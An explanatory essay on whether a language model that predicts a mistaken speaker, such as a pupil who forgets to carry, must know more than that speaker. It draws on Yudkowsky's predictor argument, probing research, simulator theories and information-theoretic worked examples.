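# Why predicting a mistaken character requires knowing more than the character

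## What is a text predictor doing when it writes a character who is wrong?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text. Developers feed a model an enormous amount of writing and adjust it until it gives high probability to the words that come next. Much of that writing contains errors. People misremember dates, tell lies and make arithmetic mistakes, and novelists invent characters who do the same. To predict such text well, a model must predict the errors too, and it is not obvious how much it must know to do so. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that predicting a mistake can take more knowledge than making one. A model might also know the truth simply because it learned it from better-informed text elsewhere.

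A pupil has written 26 + 17 = 33 and 58 + 25 = 73 in an exercise book, and the next line begins 37 + 48 =. The right answer is 85, but a good predictor will predict 75, because this pupil adds each column correctly and never carries. The pupil would add 7 and 8 to get 15, write the 5, forget the 1, and then add 3 and 4 to get 7.

This page involves three parties that are easy to confuse. The predictor is the trained model, which assigns probabilities to what comes next. The character is the speaker whose words it predicts, here the pupil. The author is whoever wrote the page. In a real exercise book, the pupil is also the author and may not know that the answer is 85. But the same three lines could come from a handbook for teachers, whose author knows the answer and wrote 75 to illustrate a forgotten carry. The predictor gets only the text, and the three sums are consistent with either kind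 of page.

When a model generates text by itself, it does the author's work, so a wrong answer can have several causes. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) discuss a story in which a character states that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, may believe it too, or may be unable to write a better-informed character. The number might also be part of a coded message to the reader. They think that when a chatbot miscounts the letter r in "strawberry", the underlying model probably does not know the count.

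The same confusion can arise with sums, because models make carrying mistakes of their own. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) explains one type simply: the model works from left to right, gets the other digits right, and errs with a fixed probability at each carry of a certain kind. This often fits the observed mistakes. So a single 75 might be an occasional slip by the model, whereas the pupil gets 75 by consistently following a faulty rule. Several answers in a row make the two easier to distinguish, because a model that independently missed one carry in ten would miss three in a row about once in a thousand tries, while the pupil would miss all three every time.

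### The penalty for a wrong prediction

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how the training works. At each position in a text, the model takes in what comes before and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The penalty, called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average penalty.

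If the pupil writes 75, and 75 counts as one token, a predictor that gave it probability 0.5 gets a penalty of −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. A predictor that gave it probability 0.01, perhaps because it had put nearly all the probability on 85, gets a penalty of −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.64 bits. The penalty is no smaller because 85 is the correct answer. On the answer page of a textbook, the same confidence in 85 would have led to almost no penalty.

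During training, the model always predicts from the real preceding text, even where its own predictions were different. If it predicted 43 on the first line of the exercise book and the pupil wrote 33, it can use that 33 as evidence of how this pupil adds when it predicts the third line.

Log loss scores a model's predictions but doesn't determine how the model makes them. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction, though a person doing a sum simply carries the one. A model could arrive at the character's wrong answer, 75, by recalling similar worksheets, by adding each column without carrying, or by working out the correct answer, 85, and subtracting 10. All three methods could receive the same penalty on this line, but only the last computes the correct answer.

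### One model, many speakers

The same model can continue a physicist's lecture and a child's homework because its probabilities depend on the preceding text. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author. One type believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and no label showing the author's type. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles, each ten propositions long, and then used it to generate new ones. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believes everything. These shares are close to the equal thirds in the training data.

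The network had therefore learned to stay consistent with one author within an article, although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself. To do that, it had to infer the type of author from the first few propositions. Andreas concludes that we should not expect a model trained on people with incompatible beliefs to have beliefs of its own, and that beliefs belong to the individuals it models at a given moment. His toy world is a poor test of that broader claim because nothing in it makes A truer than B. In real text, facts about arithmetic and boiling water influence what thousands of authors write, and a predictor could learn those regularities as well as the differences between the authors.

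A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into a chatbot, a kind of post-trained model, by training it further on instructions paired with good responses and on judgments about which of two responses is better. Marks and colleagues argue that this further training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, whom the model then writes much as it would write a character in a story. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model* summary for general readers, the user is talking to that character and not to the AI itself. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot to play a muddled pupil is asking one character, trained to be knowledgeable, to play another. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete this account is.

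Post-training seems to make models worse at predicting people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and used log loss to measure how well models predicted each response, including errors. Base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But for instruction-tuned models in the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. In further analyses, overconfidence about noisy human behaviour did not fully explain why post-trained models did worse.

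The researchers also gave the models details about each participant, such as age and education, but this made almost no difference. The transcripts already contained the participant's earlier responses, which may be better evidence, just as a teacher can learn more about a pupil from two wrong sums than from the pupil's age.

### What "the predictor knows" can mean

Saying that a predictor knows that 37 + 48 = 85 can mean only that the model contains this information, and that someone can show its effect on the outputs or recover it from the model's internal states. This claim needs no theory of machine consciousness. There are three main ways to check it.

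The simplest way to test whether a model knows the right answer is to give it the same sum without the pupil and see whether it answers 85. One right answer could be luck, so Smolin and Wilder (2026) use a stricter test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They infer a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and check whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. It proved useful for highly capable models.

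However, a new prompt can do more than reveal what was already there. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. It is hard to tell which has happened. If the model answers 85 when it is addressed as a calculator, this shows that it can produce 85, but not that anything inside it represented 85 while it was writing the pupil's answer.

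A wrong answer in the new context doesn't settle what the model knows either. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) measures knowledge of a question by pairing each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and finding the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Suppose the wrong candidates for 37 + 48 are 75, 95 and 715, the last from a pupil who writes down the whole 15 instead of carrying the 1. A model that scores 85 above 75 and 95 but below 715 gets two thirds.

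The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a classifier that reads its internal states. Gekhman and colleagues compared the two methods on about 1,700 factual questions with three open models. The internal scores showed more knowledge in every model, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the internal method ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

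A classifier of this sort is called a probe. To build one that detects truth, a researcher runs a model on many statements labelled true or false and records the numbers that represent each statement at some layer. The researcher then trains a simple classifier to predict the label from those numbers and tests it on statements not used in training. In the encyclopedia experiment, a probe applied to the network's state at the fifth token of an article identified the type of author with 98% accuracy.

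*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the problems with probes. A flexible probe may memorise its training examples, so its accuracy may reflect the probe more than the model. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, most of its success is probably memorisation. A probe also finds only the property the researcher chose to look for. The most serious limitation is that a probe shows only correlation. A model's internal states can contain information that plays no part in its predictions. Belinkov cites experiments in which researchers erased a property that probes read easily, and the model's performance hardly suffered.

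An intervention directly tests whether a model uses information in its internal state, by changing that state and observing the output. When Andreas started his network from the average internal state for A articles, it produced A propositions 89% of the time. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, made a more targeted change in larger models. In their texts, for example, Anna believes a cup is blue when it is actually red. Capable models answer "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked about the cup. The researchers copied a small part of the model's internal state from a second text, with a different colour, into its run on the first and changed nothing else. The answer switched to the second text's colour.

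That slice held a colour without marking it as belief or fact. A different slice, active at the question, controlled whether the model reported the belief or the fact, and swapping it could turn an answer about Anna's belief into an answer about the real cup. Such a search may find a slice that changes the answer when swapped but plays no part in the model's normal operation, so Steele and colleagues compared their results with random slices and removed the question slices to confirm that ordinary answers depended on them. Their texts are very short and formulaic, so the result is clear but covers only a narrow range of text.

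Even a successful intervention doesn't show why the model came to have the information. The model may need it to predict the character's words as well as it does, or may have acquired it from other text and not need it for this character. A model trained on thousands of arithmetic textbooks will know that 37 + 48 = 85 whether or not that helps it predict what the pupil writes. Belinkov reports a related finding by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who built training tasks in which a certain property was useless and found that probes could still learn to read it from the model.

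### Ignorance, lying, dramatic irony and predictable error

Characters can be wrong, or say wrong things, in ways that make different demands on a predictor. The simplest way is ignorance. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt made Pat a physicist, Pat predicted that they would fall at the same rate. When it made Pat someone who had never seen the demonstration, Pat expected the bowling ball to land first, and the model then explained in the narrator's voice why this was incorrect.

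A liar knows the truth and chooses what to say in order to hide it. In another of Andreas's examples, Syd eats the lunch that Lou left in the office freezer and refills the lunchbox from a vending machine so that Lou will not notice. If Lou asks later, Syd's answer will depend on what really happened and how much of it Lou could find out.

In dramatic irony, the audience knows something that a character does not. Marks and colleagues give a story continued by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, unaware that he has been pursuing the same job for months. The text mentions David's pursuit of the job before Linda makes her request, so the predictor does not have to supply that fact from its training, as it had to supply the relevant fact in the example of Pat and the vacuum chamber. But it does have to use the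 fact to write David while writing Linda as unaware of it.

The pupil's 75 is a predictable error of a kind that educational researchers have studied for decades. Brown and VanLehn describe computer programs that analysed the work of thousands of students and yielded a large catalogue of precisely defined "bugs" in subtraction. Forgetting to carry is one of six misconceptions that *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) uses to create simulated students. *MalruleLib* (2026) notes that misconceptions, once formed, resist correction, and gives the example of a child who writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, adding the tops and the bottoms. It also recounts how Brown and Burton, who began this line of work in the 1970s, described systematic errors as small edits to a correct procedure. The pupil's error fits that description, because column addition without the carrying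 step gives 75 for 37 + 48 every time.

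## Why would predicting a mistake take more knowledge than making it?

A pupil only has to forget a carry to write 75 for 37 + 48, but predicting that answer requires knowing something about how the pupil adds. Yudkowsky (2023) uses this difference in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* to argue against the view that a language model trained to imitate human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it.

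Yudkowsky replies that a model scores well in training by predicting which errors people make, rather than by imitating people. A mind that could predict your errors would have to know you in detail. He compares the model to an actress asked to play you, who would guess which errors you would make and then act them out. Guessing correctly wouldn't make her as error-prone as you are.

The essay also gives examples that involve no errors. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, and one line reads 8633, 89, 97. The writer could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. A predictor sees 8633 first and has to factor it, which gets much harder as the primes get larger. Yudkowsky also imagines pages that give a hash followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns any text into a scrambled string that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. Writing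 such a page takes little effort, but predicting the text from the hash requires reversing the function.

The writer of such a page starts with the answer, which the predictor doesn't have. Tom Shlomi, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, pointed out that texts often describe an outcome before the events that led to it. Even when a text follows the order of events, its writer can make things up. Yudkowsky imagines someone who, asked for random words, says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Saying "mongo" takes no skill, but giving it a 20% probability beforehand would take an astonishing understanding of the speaker.

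Yudkowsky's example of imitation is generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce samples that a second network cannot tell from real ones. An imitator of schoolwork could write any plausible wrong answer to 37 + 48, while a predictor is penalized unless it expected the answer this pupil wrote. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the comparison fails once an imitator has to continue a given text. If the hash is already on the page, a convincing continuation has to match it, and if two of the pupil's sums are there, a convincing third answer has to fit them. So the difference in difficulty depends largely on whether a system can choose its own starting point.

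### The argument in steps

The part of Yudkowsky's argument that concerns mistakes can be laid out like this:

1. Training scores a model on the probability it gives to the words a person actually wrote, mistakes included.
2. A person can make a mistake without knowing that it is one, or what caused it.
3. To expect a particular mistake, a predictor needs information about what produces it.
4. The person who makes the mistake may lack some of that information.
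5. A model that acquires the information gets a lower penalty, so training favours acquiring it.

A model trained to predict people's mistakes can learn things that those people don't know, so its ability to write their mistakes convincingly is no evidence that it shares their limits. The essay *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* draws the same lesson from Yudkowsky, that a model skilled at predicting a text need not be close in cognitive power to whatever produced it.

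None of these steps implies that the missing information is the right answer. The actress has to know which error you will make, but she might know that without knowing the truth. The pupil may not realise that they never carry, so a predictor that has inferred this from two earlier sums may know something the pupil doesn't, even if it doesn't know that 37 + 48 is 85.

### The fact and the pattern of the error

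A predictor may need to know the fact the speaker gets wrong, the pattern of the error, or both. Suppose a dishonest waiter adds £5 to every bill. For dishes at £12, £9 and £14, the waiter will ask for £40. To predict this, a model has to add up the prices correctly and know about the extra £5.

The pupil needs only the pattern, because adding without carrying never involves the number 85. Knowing the fact doesn't much help a predictor that has the pattern wrong. If it concluded from the first two sums that this pupil's answers are always 10 too low, it would predict 45 for 21 + 34. The pupil would correctly write 55, because that sum has nothing to carry.

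Predicting some falsehoods takes even less knowledge. "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" is false, but a model trained on thousands of repetitions of the saying can complete it after three words without any knowledge of lightning. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* makes this objection more generally. A program given many lists of primes could continue one without any concept of a prime, and someone who has lived through several lockdowns might predict the next one without analysing the data behind the government's decision. But the commenter thinks nobody can reliably predict genuinely new intelligent actions without being intelligent.

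This objection is correct about slogans, so the argument applies only to errors that a predictor cannot simply remember. Even some of those can be predicted without knowing the truth. For example, if a pupil never carries when adding, a predictor can work out the pupil's wrong answer to a sum that no one has set before.

The important distinction is between required and incidental knowledge. Knowledge is required if a model would predict the character's words less well without it, and incidental otherwise. Predicting the waiter's bill requires correct addition, but a model can predict the answer of the pupil who never carries just as well without the number 85.

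The argument holds only if a model needs to know the truth to predict mistakes. A model that merely learned addition from textbooks is not evidence for this, because it might not need addition to predict wrong sums.

A predictor may need a fact to predict one speaker but not another in the same text. If a teacher writes "85" in red under the pupil's 75, the predictor needs the right answer only for the teacher's line. The AI researcher Beth Barnes points out in *'simulator' framing and confusions about LLMs* that training encourages a model to compute things at one position in a text that will help it at later positions. So a model might represent 85 while it is predicting the pupil's 75, because a correction could follow. A researcher who found 85 inside the model at that moment could not conclude that the model needed it to predict 75.

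*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives an example, credited to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which a predictor needs knowledge that the writers lack. Doctors are recording cases of a new disease that they don't understand. They write that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. A theory of the disease would help a model predict the fever before reading about it.

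The doctors in this example are ignorant, but their notes are accurate. Suppose they also wrongly diagnosed every case as influenza. A model could predict the word "influenza" from their habit alone, and would need the theory only to predict the symptoms. If their wrong diagnoses varied with the true course of the illness, a better understanding of the disease might help the model predict the diagnoses too.

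### Simulators and role-players

Two other accounts of language models also separate the model from the characters it writes. The first appeared in Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), written under the pseudonym janus. As Scott Alexander explains in *Janus' Simulators*, janus thought that models like GPT didn't fit earlier writers' ideas of AI systems as agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders or oracles that answer questions.

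Janus calls such a model a simulator and its characters simulacra. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern both people and rocks but are neither. Similarly, a model learns general rules for how text continues, and these rules can produce a physicist in one passage and a confused student in the next.

On this view, the rules can contain far more than any character knows. Janus argues that what a model could learn from its data is limited by everything the texts jointly imply about the world, not by the most capable person who appears in them. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* describes the model as a puppet master whose puppets may be much less intelligent than it is.

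In the second account, *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds suggest that we think of a chatbot as playing a role, so that we can use everyday words such as "belief" and "desire" without forgetting how unlike a human the system is. They think a performer in improvised theatre is a better comparison than an actor who has studied a part in advance, because the model doesn't commit to a single character at the start. It keeps a range of possible characters, each consistent with the conversation so far, and gives them different probabilities.

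The first sum in the exercise book could have been written by a pupil who never carries or by a good pupil who slipped once, and the second sum makes the pupil who never carries more likely. Unlike the pupil, the predictor has other ways of adding available and can identify which one fits. Yudkowsky's actress, by contrast, already knows which character she is playing.

Both accounts therefore allow a predictor to know more than its character, but neither implies that the predictor knows the particular fact the character gets wrong. A simulator could produce this pupil's answers by applying a rule for adding without carrying, and an improviser could settle on the same rule after two lines.

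Yudkowsky rejects the word "simulator" as well. He argues that working out exactly who is speaking is harder than saying what that person would say, so he doubts that a model is mostly an ability to be anyone, with a simpler part that picks the right person. Janus replies that a predictor becomes a simulator when you repeatedly sample from its predictions and feed each sample back in.

A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* found a case where predicting text differs from simulating it, though for most text the distinction matters little. Suppose a page gives a hash and then the sentence that was hashed. A program could simulate such a page by choosing a sentence, computing its hash, and printing the hash followed by the sentence. Log loss discourages a model from doing this. The model has no way to determine which sentence the real author chose, so if it gave high probability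 to the hash of its own sentence, it would almost always be wrong. If the hash uses 16 possible characters, the model does best to give each one a probability of 1/16, for a loss of 4 bits per character. When the model then generates a page, it prints a random string followed by an unrelated sentence. No real author would have produced that page, even though the model's predictions are as good as it can make them.

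### Reviews of films that don't exist

Barnes thinks calling a model a simulator adds little to saying that it predicts which token would come next in its training data. If someone asks a model for the results of an expensive experiment that nobody has run, even a very good predictor might give the results a person would have made up for such a text, rather than those the experiment would produce.

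*You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* (2023) raises a similar problem with characters. Its author asked ChatGPT for reviews of imaginary films by characters known for telling the truth. The characters reviewed the films, although one might expect simulated truthful people to say they had never heard of them. The essay attributes this to the training data. People on the internet seldom ask about films that don't exist, and those who haven't seen a film seldom reply to say so, so most of the answers come from people who have seen the film and have an opinion.

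The replies defend the simulation picture in two ways. One is that asking for a review by Spock, the logical officer from *Star Trek*, may already imply that he has watched the film. The author then has to invent a world where the film exists, just as the author has already accepted one where Spock exists. Another commenter suggests that ChatGPT simulates a skewed sample of people, those who always have an answer.

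These replies are reasonable, but they make the simulation picture hard to test. The model counts as having simulated an honest person if the character refuses to review the film, and also if the character reviews it, because then the honest person is in another world. One of the defenders concedes that such reinterpretation is possible in essentially every case, and recommends using these pictures for inspiration but setting them aside for detailed analysis.

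Yudkowsky's argument still holds despite this objection, because it is about predicting text and doesn't require the model to simulate Spock faithfully. However, the film reviews show that a character's false statement may come from the conventions of a kind of writing rather than from an error in the character's mind. We also can't tell from the reviews whether the model knew the film was imaginary, since it could have written the same review either way.

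Barnes thinks it should be possible to distinguish some of these cases by looking inside the model. In her example, a prompt gives only the title of a blog post and asks what the post says, and the model answers as if it had read the whole post. She thinks a model could learn to distinguish this from real quotation, because copying a passage from earlier in the text and inventing one involve quite different computations. Some people had told her it could not, since the model is simulating a reader either way.

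### When the author already knows

In fiction, the author already knows more than the mistaken character. Suppose a crime novelist decides that the gardener is the murderer and has the inspector arrest the nephew. A predictor that knew as much as the novelist would know more than the inspector, but it wouldn't need to know more than the novelist. This limits what fiction can show, because a model that writes an ignorant inspector well may only know as much as a well-informed author.

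That is still enough to distinguish the model from the character. If the novelist's knowledge affects what the inspector says, a predictor with only the inspector's knowledge will do worse than one that also has the novelist's. The obvious evidence, which all points to the nephew, may be enough to predict the arrest, but suspecting the gardener helps to predict which small detail the inspector will dismiss as unimportant.

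A predictor also has to work harder than the author to know what the author knows. The novelist decided who the murderer was, while the predictor has to infer it from the pages so far. The novelist can also finish the last chapter and then go back to plant a clue in the first. Yudkowsky makes a related point that people can spend hours or days writing and revising text that a model has to predict word by word, as it comes.

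The exercise book has no author who knows more than the pupil. If the pupil's mistakes depended on facts the pupil didn't know, a model predicting them would have to get those facts from somewhere other than the pupil's understanding. The doctors' case notes show how writing can depend on facts the writer doesn't know, because the disease affects what the doctors write even though they don't understand it.

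### Does training get that far?

The fifth step is only that training favours useful knowledge, and a model may not acquire everything that would lower its penalty. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made this objection in a reply to Yudkowsky. Kulveit agreed that predicting internet text doesn't limit a model to human ability. But he rejected Yudkowsky's inference that, because the training task is harder than being an actual human, it would be surprising if models ended up thinking the way humans do.

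Kulveit argued that we learn very little about a system from the difficulty of the task it attempts. For example, some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, which is impossible, but that tells us little about their minds. Human brains also try to predict what they will see and hear, and doing that perfectly would require understanding everything that can be understood in the observable universe. Brains and models have limited resources, so what they learn depends on how they are built and on which predictions are worth the effort.

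Christiano gave another example, a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption. If a trained program wins a third of its games, it is doing no better than chance, and we learn nothing interesting about it from the difficulty of perfect play. *quick thoughts on language models* makes the same criticism of the "mongo" example, which shows only that perfect prediction would be far beyond human ability.

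Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the narrower claim that being an actual human is not enough to solve the model's task. He accepted a commenter's reading that humans are only so good at such tasks, and that a system trained on those tasks won't necessarily stop at the human level. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* agreed with this version but complained that the essay's title and last line make a bolder claim about what models are, while its examples support a claim about what they are trained to do.

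The narrower claim refutes the idea that human text sets a ceiling, but it doesn't show that a given model has learned the facts behind a given character's mistakes. Log loss counts every token, and a pupil's wrong answer is a tiny share of the training text. One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* compares training to compression, in which a way of recognising patterns has to save more space than it takes up. Correct addition could easily do so, because it helps predict textbooks, invoices and accounts. A detailed model of one person's rare lapses probably wouldn't. Training therefore favours learning the truth even where predicting the character's mistake doesn't require it.

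Later stages of training can add still more incidental knowledge. The reviewer also noted that developers now use synthetic data and human feedback, and that by 2024 the question of what a model could learn purely from predicting human text had become one of little practical importance. If developers reward a model for correct answers to sums, it may have learned that 37 + 48 = 85 for reasons unrelated to predicting pupils' answers.

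Christiano also asked whether a model might do its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting it. Log loss alone cannot settle this. One test is to have the model forecast the outcome of a news story, first directly and then by writing out a person's step-by-step reasoning. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying the steps that people use. Such a model might find the right answer to a difficult sum by writing a careful mathematician's working, but might never find it while writing a single line by a confused pupil.

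Kulveit also applied the point about limited resources to mistakes. The easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to copy the process that produced it. A model can predict our pupil's answers by adding without carrying, as the pupil does. It doesn't need the right answer, but it does need a wider range of methods than the pupil, because it has to recognise from the earlier sums that this is the one to copy.

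Kulveit wrote that random errors are more like lottery numbers, and that a mind that could foresee them would be extraordinary. But a predictor can benefit from knowing the truth without foreseeing a slip. Suppose another pupil usually carries correctly and occasionally forgets. If nothing on the page shows when the next slip will come, the predictor should put most of its probability on 85 and a little on 75. To do that, it has to know that 85 is the right answer. How much this knowledge helps depends on how often the pupil slips.

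## When does knowing the truth improve the prediction of an error?

Knowing the truth helps to predict a speaker whenever the speaker's words depend on it, even if the speaker is always wrong. Suppose a player draws a card from a shuffled pack, looks at it, and announces that it is red or black. A predictor that sees only the transcript can't do better than give each colour a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of 1 bit. A predictor that also sees the card has no penalty if the player is honest, and none if the player always lies, because a liar who sees a red card will say "black". But if the player announces a colour without looking, seeing the card doesn't help, and the penalty stays at 1 bit.

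These savings are instances of a general formula. Call the text so far X, the character's next words Y, and the truth T. Suppose the character says y with probability p(y), and the predictor gives it probability q(y). The predictor's average penalty is

Σ p(y) log₂ 1/q(y) = Σ p(y) log₂ 1/p(y) + Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)/q(y)

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if the predictor's probabilities match the character's. So the first term on the right, called the entropy, is the lowest average penalty that any predictor can reach. The usual notation for it, averaged over contexts, is H(Y|X) if the predictor knows only X, and H(Y|X,T) if it also knows T. The difference is what the truth is worth:

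I(Y;T|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,T)

The conditional mutual information between the truth and the character's next words, given the context, is the average number of bits that knowing the truth would save an ideal predictor that already has the context. It is zero if the truth and those words are independent given the context, and positive otherwise.

Under this formula, knowing the truth can help as much in predicting a character who is usually wrong as one who is usually right. For a card player who tells the truth 95% of the time, seeing the card saves 0.71 bits. At 80% it saves 0.28 bits, and at 50% it saves nothing. Below 50% the saving rises again, reaching 0.71 bits for a player who tells the truth only 5% of the time.

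That symmetry exists because there is only one way to be wrong about red and black. Suppose the player has to name the suit, and a liar picks one of the three wrong suits at random. Seeing the card then lowers the penalty from 2 bits to log₂ 3, or about 1.58, a reduction of only 0.42. If there were 200 possible answers and the liar picked one of the 199 wrong ones at random, the reduction would be less than a hundredth of a bit. Knowing the truth helps more when the liar departs from it more systematically. If the liar always swaps hearts with diamonds and clubs with spades, anyone who sees the card can predict the answer perfectly, which lowers the penalty by the full 2 bits.

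A consistent liar answers every yes/no question with the opposite of the truth. A model that could predict all of these answers, including those to new questions, would have enough information to answer every question correctly by swapping yes and no. It might still have nothing inside it that marks the swapped answers as true.

### When the question already settles the answer

The sum 37 + 48 determines the answer 85, whereas the transcript of the card game doesn't contain the colour of the card. In arithmetic, T follows from X, so the formula gives zero for every pupil, careful or careless. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power gains nothing from being told the answer, because it could have worked that out. The two primes in Yudkowsky's example also follow from their product, although finding them may take an enormous amount of work.

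General knowledge raises a similar problem. The question "What is the capital of Australia?" has one right answer, which an ideal predictor would already have but a real model must have stored. For real predictors, we need a measure that accounts for what they can compute and store.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to the set V of prediction methods that an observer can use. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty that any method in V achieves when it predicts Y from X. The usable information in X is how much lower this penalty is than it would be without X. If V contains every possible method, usable information is the same as ordinary information. The definition requires that the observer can always ignore X, so extra information never makes the best prediction worse.

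Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. In ordinary information theory, an encrypted message contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the original does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For an observer who can't decrypt it, the message is almost useless. Decryption therefore creates usable information, even though, by a basic theorem, processing a message can never increase the ordinary information in it. Working out that 37 + 48 is 85 likewise creates usable information for a predictor of the pupil's answers.

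To value the truth for a predictor that already has the question, we need the conditional version of this measure, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as the usable information one variable adds beyond another. Here it is

I_V(T → Y | X) = H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,T)

Knowing the answer 85 may improve the prediction by several bits if V contains only methods that can't add, but it doesn't help if V contains a method that adds correctly and then predicts from the sum. Nobody gives a language model the right answer during training, so those several bits are best read as the improvement it would get from learning to add. The size of that improvement depends on the choice of V, and nobody knows exactly which methods belong in V for a large neural network.

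### A pupil who sometimes forgets to carry

Suppose there are 200 possible answers to 37 + 48, and the pupil usually carries but occasionally forgets to. The pupil writes 85 in 80% of cases and 75 in 15%, and the remaining 5% is spread evenly over the other 198 numbers.

A predictor that knows no arithmetic gives every answer a probability of 1/200 and pays log₂ 200, or about 7.64 bits.

A second predictor is given the right answer and the pupil's error rate, but not which wrong answers the pupil tends to give. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to 85, the right answer, and divides the other 0.2 evenly among 199 other numbers. Its loss is 0.322 bits when the pupil is right and 9.96 bits when the pupil is wrong, an average of about 2.25 bits.

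A third predictor also accounts for the forgotten carry, so it gives 75 a probability of 0.15. Its loss is 0.322 bits for 85, 2.74 for 75 and 11.95 for any other answer, or about 1.27 bits on average. Since its probabilities match the pupil's actual frequencies, no predictor with the same information about the pupil can have a lower average loss.

Most of the improvement in predicting this pupil's next answer therefore comes from knowing the correct sum, which reduces the number of bits needed by 5.39. Knowing the carry error reduces it by another 0.98. The carry error helps even less without the correct sum. A predictor that knew the pupil writes 75 in 15% of cases, but not which of the other numbers was right, would need 7.10 bits, only 0.54 fewer than a predictor that knew nothing.

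Learning to add would save the full 7.64 bits on an answer key that always gives 85. It would still save about 70% of that on the pupil's exercise book, even though the pupil gets one sum in five wrong. This is a reason to expect models to learn correct arithmetic from flawed examples, which researchers have tested by training models on random and rule-based errors.

Knowing the correct answer improves the prediction less as the pupil forgets the carry more often. Suppose the pupil now writes 75 in 75% of cases and 85 in 20%, with the remaining 5% still spread over other numbers. For a predictor that already knows about the carry error, knowing the correct answer improves the prediction by 5.84 bits with the original pupil but only 1.35 bits with this one. If the pupil writes 75 in 95% of cases and 85 no more often than any other number, it adds almost nothing.

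The second and third predictors differ in a skill that education researchers treat as separate from knowing the subject. A teacher who can add perfectly may still not know which wrong answers students find tempting. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset for testing models on students' work, calls this skill knowledge of student misconceptions and cites research showing that students learn more from teachers who can predict their most common wrong answers.

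Language models have the same gap. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, found that models were much worse at simulating a specific student error than at reasoning correctly. They generated artificial examples of mistakes by checking that the misconception led to the wrong answer and the wrong answer led back to the misconception. Training on these examples made models better at producing the wrong answer from a given misconception and at inferring the misconception from the answer. So a model may find the carry error harder to learn than the truth, even though knowing the error improves prediction less in the worked example.

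### Faulty rules

A predictor that applies the pupil's rule of never carrying gives 75 a probability of 1. Its loss is zero, so knowing the right answer, 85, can't improve its prediction. The right answer is also a poor substitute for the rule. A predictor that knew only that the pupil would not write 85 would still have 199 numbers to choose from, and its loss would be less than a hundredth of a bit lower than if it knew nothing.

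Real pupils make errors of this kind. *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) explains what Brown and Burton added to earlier descriptions of these errors when they described them as bugs in 1978. If a teacher says that a student has trouble borrowing across zero, we can predict that the student will get 305 − 117 wrong and 315 − 117 right, but not what the wrong answer will be. Brown and Burton's approach lets us predict that answer because it identifies the step missing from the student's procedure.

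The correct way to do 305 − 117 is to borrow from the 3, change the 0 to a 9, and subtract 7 from 15. A student with the Borrow-Across-Zero bug skips the step that changes the 0. The student takes 1 from the 3 and writes 15 − 7 = 8 in the units column. The tens column still has a 0 on top, so the student borrows from the hundreds again and writes 10 − 1 = 9. That leaves 1 − 1 in the hundreds, so the student answers 98 instead of 188.

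In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) say that a student has a bug only if the bug generates all the student's answers on a test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones. Random errors are therefore unlikely to look like a rule. Another bug in their catalogue is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, whichever is on top, which gives 81 − 38 = 57.

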